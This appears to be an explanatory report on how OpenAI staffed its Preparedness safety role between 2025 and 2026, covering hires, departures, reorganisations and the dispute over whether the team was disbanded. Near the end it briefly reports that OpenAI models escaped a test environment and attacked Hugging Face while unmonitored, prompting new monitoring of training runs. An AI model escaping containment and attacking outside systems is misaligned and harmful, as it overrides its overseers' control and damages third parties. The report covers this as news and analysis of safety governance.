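Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that he had filled the job. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* reports that he hired Dylan Scandinaro from an AI safety team at Anthropic, a rival developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to prepare. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a new coding model rated High in its cybersecurity tests.

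If Candela left in late March 2025, OpenAI had gone a little over ten months without a publicly named head of Preparedness. This is the best-supported figure, because it rests on his own post from the time and fits OpenAI's published biography of him. The July 2025 date in some press accounts would shorten the gap to about seven months, but it would mean he was running Preparedness during his internship.

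Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head, which would make the gap about eighteen months, but that leaves out Candela. Even if nobody held the job alone after Madry, it was not vacant while people shared it.

OpenAI did not advertise the job for most of the ten months. The job site MisuJob dates its copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025) to 18 December, nine days before Altman's post. If that date is right, OpenAI went almost nine months without a public search, then filled the job within seven weeks of listing it. OpenAI has not explained whether it was looking privately before then or trying to manage without a head.

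Candela changed jobs again in February 2026, the month Scandinaro arrived. According to the Stackforce page, which dates from about spring 2026, he left recruiting after eight months to become a member of technical staff at OpenAI. He credits himself with doubling the company's rate of hiring and says he went back to hands-on work "to reconnect with craft". That is close to the reason he gave for the internship, which makes his account of why he left Preparedness more believable.

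There is no sign that his move was connected to Scandinaro's appointment, or that he rejoined the Preparedness team. The page also shows "CEO" under his name, but it lists no job that would account for the label, which may be the site's mistake.

### Whether the search was a concession

In April 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams shared the work. In December it wanted one "directly responsible leader" to coordinate that work and own the strategy "end-to-end". Critics can fairly call this a concession, since OpenAI would have had less reason to pay one person $555,000 for the job if the shared arrangement had been working as well as it wanted.

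OpenAI could argue that it was adding to a programme that already worked. It told applicants that the new head would "expand, strengthen, and guide this program" and that preparedness "remains a major priority". The head would also work with other teams across Safety Systems, so the company was not proposing to put all the work back under one manager.

Earlier in December, OpenAI had warned that some of its upcoming models could reach a high level of cybersecurity risk. Altman wrote that the company had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities" but needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse them.

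The wording of the job advert is weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that the work had continued, because no company would tell applicants that its safety programme had lapsed. The tests of ChatGPT agent are much better evidence. The wording supports the critics' view that the work needed a head, because it describes a "directly responsible leader", which the April arrangement lacked, at least in public.

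Growing risk also only partly explains the timing, since OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025 and waited another five months to advertise the job. None of this proves that the tests suffered in the meantime, but it suggests that by the end of the year OpenAI thought it would be better off with a head.

### Heidecke leaves and safety joins research

Scandinaro had been in the job for about five months when OpenAI reorganised the department he worked in. WIRED reported in July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving and that the company was bringing its safety and research teams together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety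 systems under her.

Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so the demands on safety kept increasing. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The company was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

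The argument for putting safety specialists close to the engineers applies to the merger too, and Glaese came from alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. But the merger also made one executive responsible for both research progress and safety. When the two conflict, the head of safety systems now has to argue for delay to that executive.

Sandhini Agarwal also left in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Axios describes her only as a former leader of safety teams, so she may already have handed over the chair of the SAG. Even so, within about a month OpenAI lost two of the people who had kept the safety work going during the vacancy.

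### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW, summarising the report, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

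After leading Preparedness for less than six months, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves.

According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change by saying that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. The company also called it streamlining. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests", which gave critics a reason to suspect a cut, but there is no report that OpenAI reduced the number of people doing the work.

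OpenAI then rejected the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and that all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

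Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, but they differ over whether those people still make up a team. The spokesperson's statement, as TNW quoted it, does not name the subject leads or mention a Head of Preparedness. Naming the head would have been the simplest reply if the team had carried on as before.

Two job listings on OpenAI's careers site slightly support the denial. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* calls Preparedness "a critical Safety Research team", and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* places work on self-improvement within that team. Neither listing has a date, so OpenAI may have written both before the end of July.

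The careers pages suggest a way to reconcile the two accounts. The three subjects the spokesperson listed are the three dangers that the second Framework tracks. Scandinaro may therefore have moved from leading the whole programme to working on one of its three parts, while staying within what OpenAI now calls Preparedness. This is a guess, and TNW does not say whether he leads the work on self-improvement or only contributes to it.

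If the guess is right, OpenAI can reasonably say that the team exists, but the job it advertised in December apparently no longer does. OpenAI had wanted one person to lead the tests, threat models and safeguards for every kind of catastrophic risk. It says that responsibility now belongs to Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

### Back to a shared arrangement

This looks much like what OpenAI described in April 2025, when it also said the work was continuing and did not mention a new head. But in 2025 the spokesperson described work divided by type, with some teams measuring what models could do and others building safeguards, while in 2026 OpenAI divided it by subject. A biology leader who handles both tests and safeguards can see whether the safeguards match the danger, which was one of the things the December listing asked the new head to ensure.

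The weakness of having separate leaders is that risks in different subjects are harder to compare. The leaders may set their thresholds differently or compete for the same staff and computing power. Some dangers also cross the boundaries between subjects. A model that is good at both AI research and hacking might be more worrying than it appears from either result alone. Someone has to combine the results, which in the new arrangement is presumably Jain's job or the SAG's.

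OpenAI also changed whom it named as responsible, from Agarwal in 2025, whose committee reviewed the work and advised on it, to Jain in 2026, who manages the people doing it. This is an improvement for outsiders because she can be held to account for the tests. But the August statement leaves open who chairs the SAG, and independent review is more important when safety and research report to the same person.

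The stakes were higher in August 2026 than when Candela left, when OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High under its Preparedness Framework. On the day of its denial, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had paused work on Astra and some of its other training. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took about 20% extra computing.

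OpenAI took these substantial precautions after Scandinaro had reportedly moved on. That supports the company's view that it can act cautiously without a dedicated head, as the ChatGPT agent decision did. TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra down, so it could have been the subject leads, Jain, the SAG or Altman. The rewriting of the Framework is more awkward for OpenAI, because it had told applicants in December that the Head of Preparedness would "refine and evolve" those rules, but had apparently given that person another job by the time it rewrote them in full.

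The escape that led to the new monitoring complicates the critics' case, because it happened while Preparedness had a head. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Estimating what models can do is the central task of Preparedness, and having a named head did not ensure that the estimate was right.
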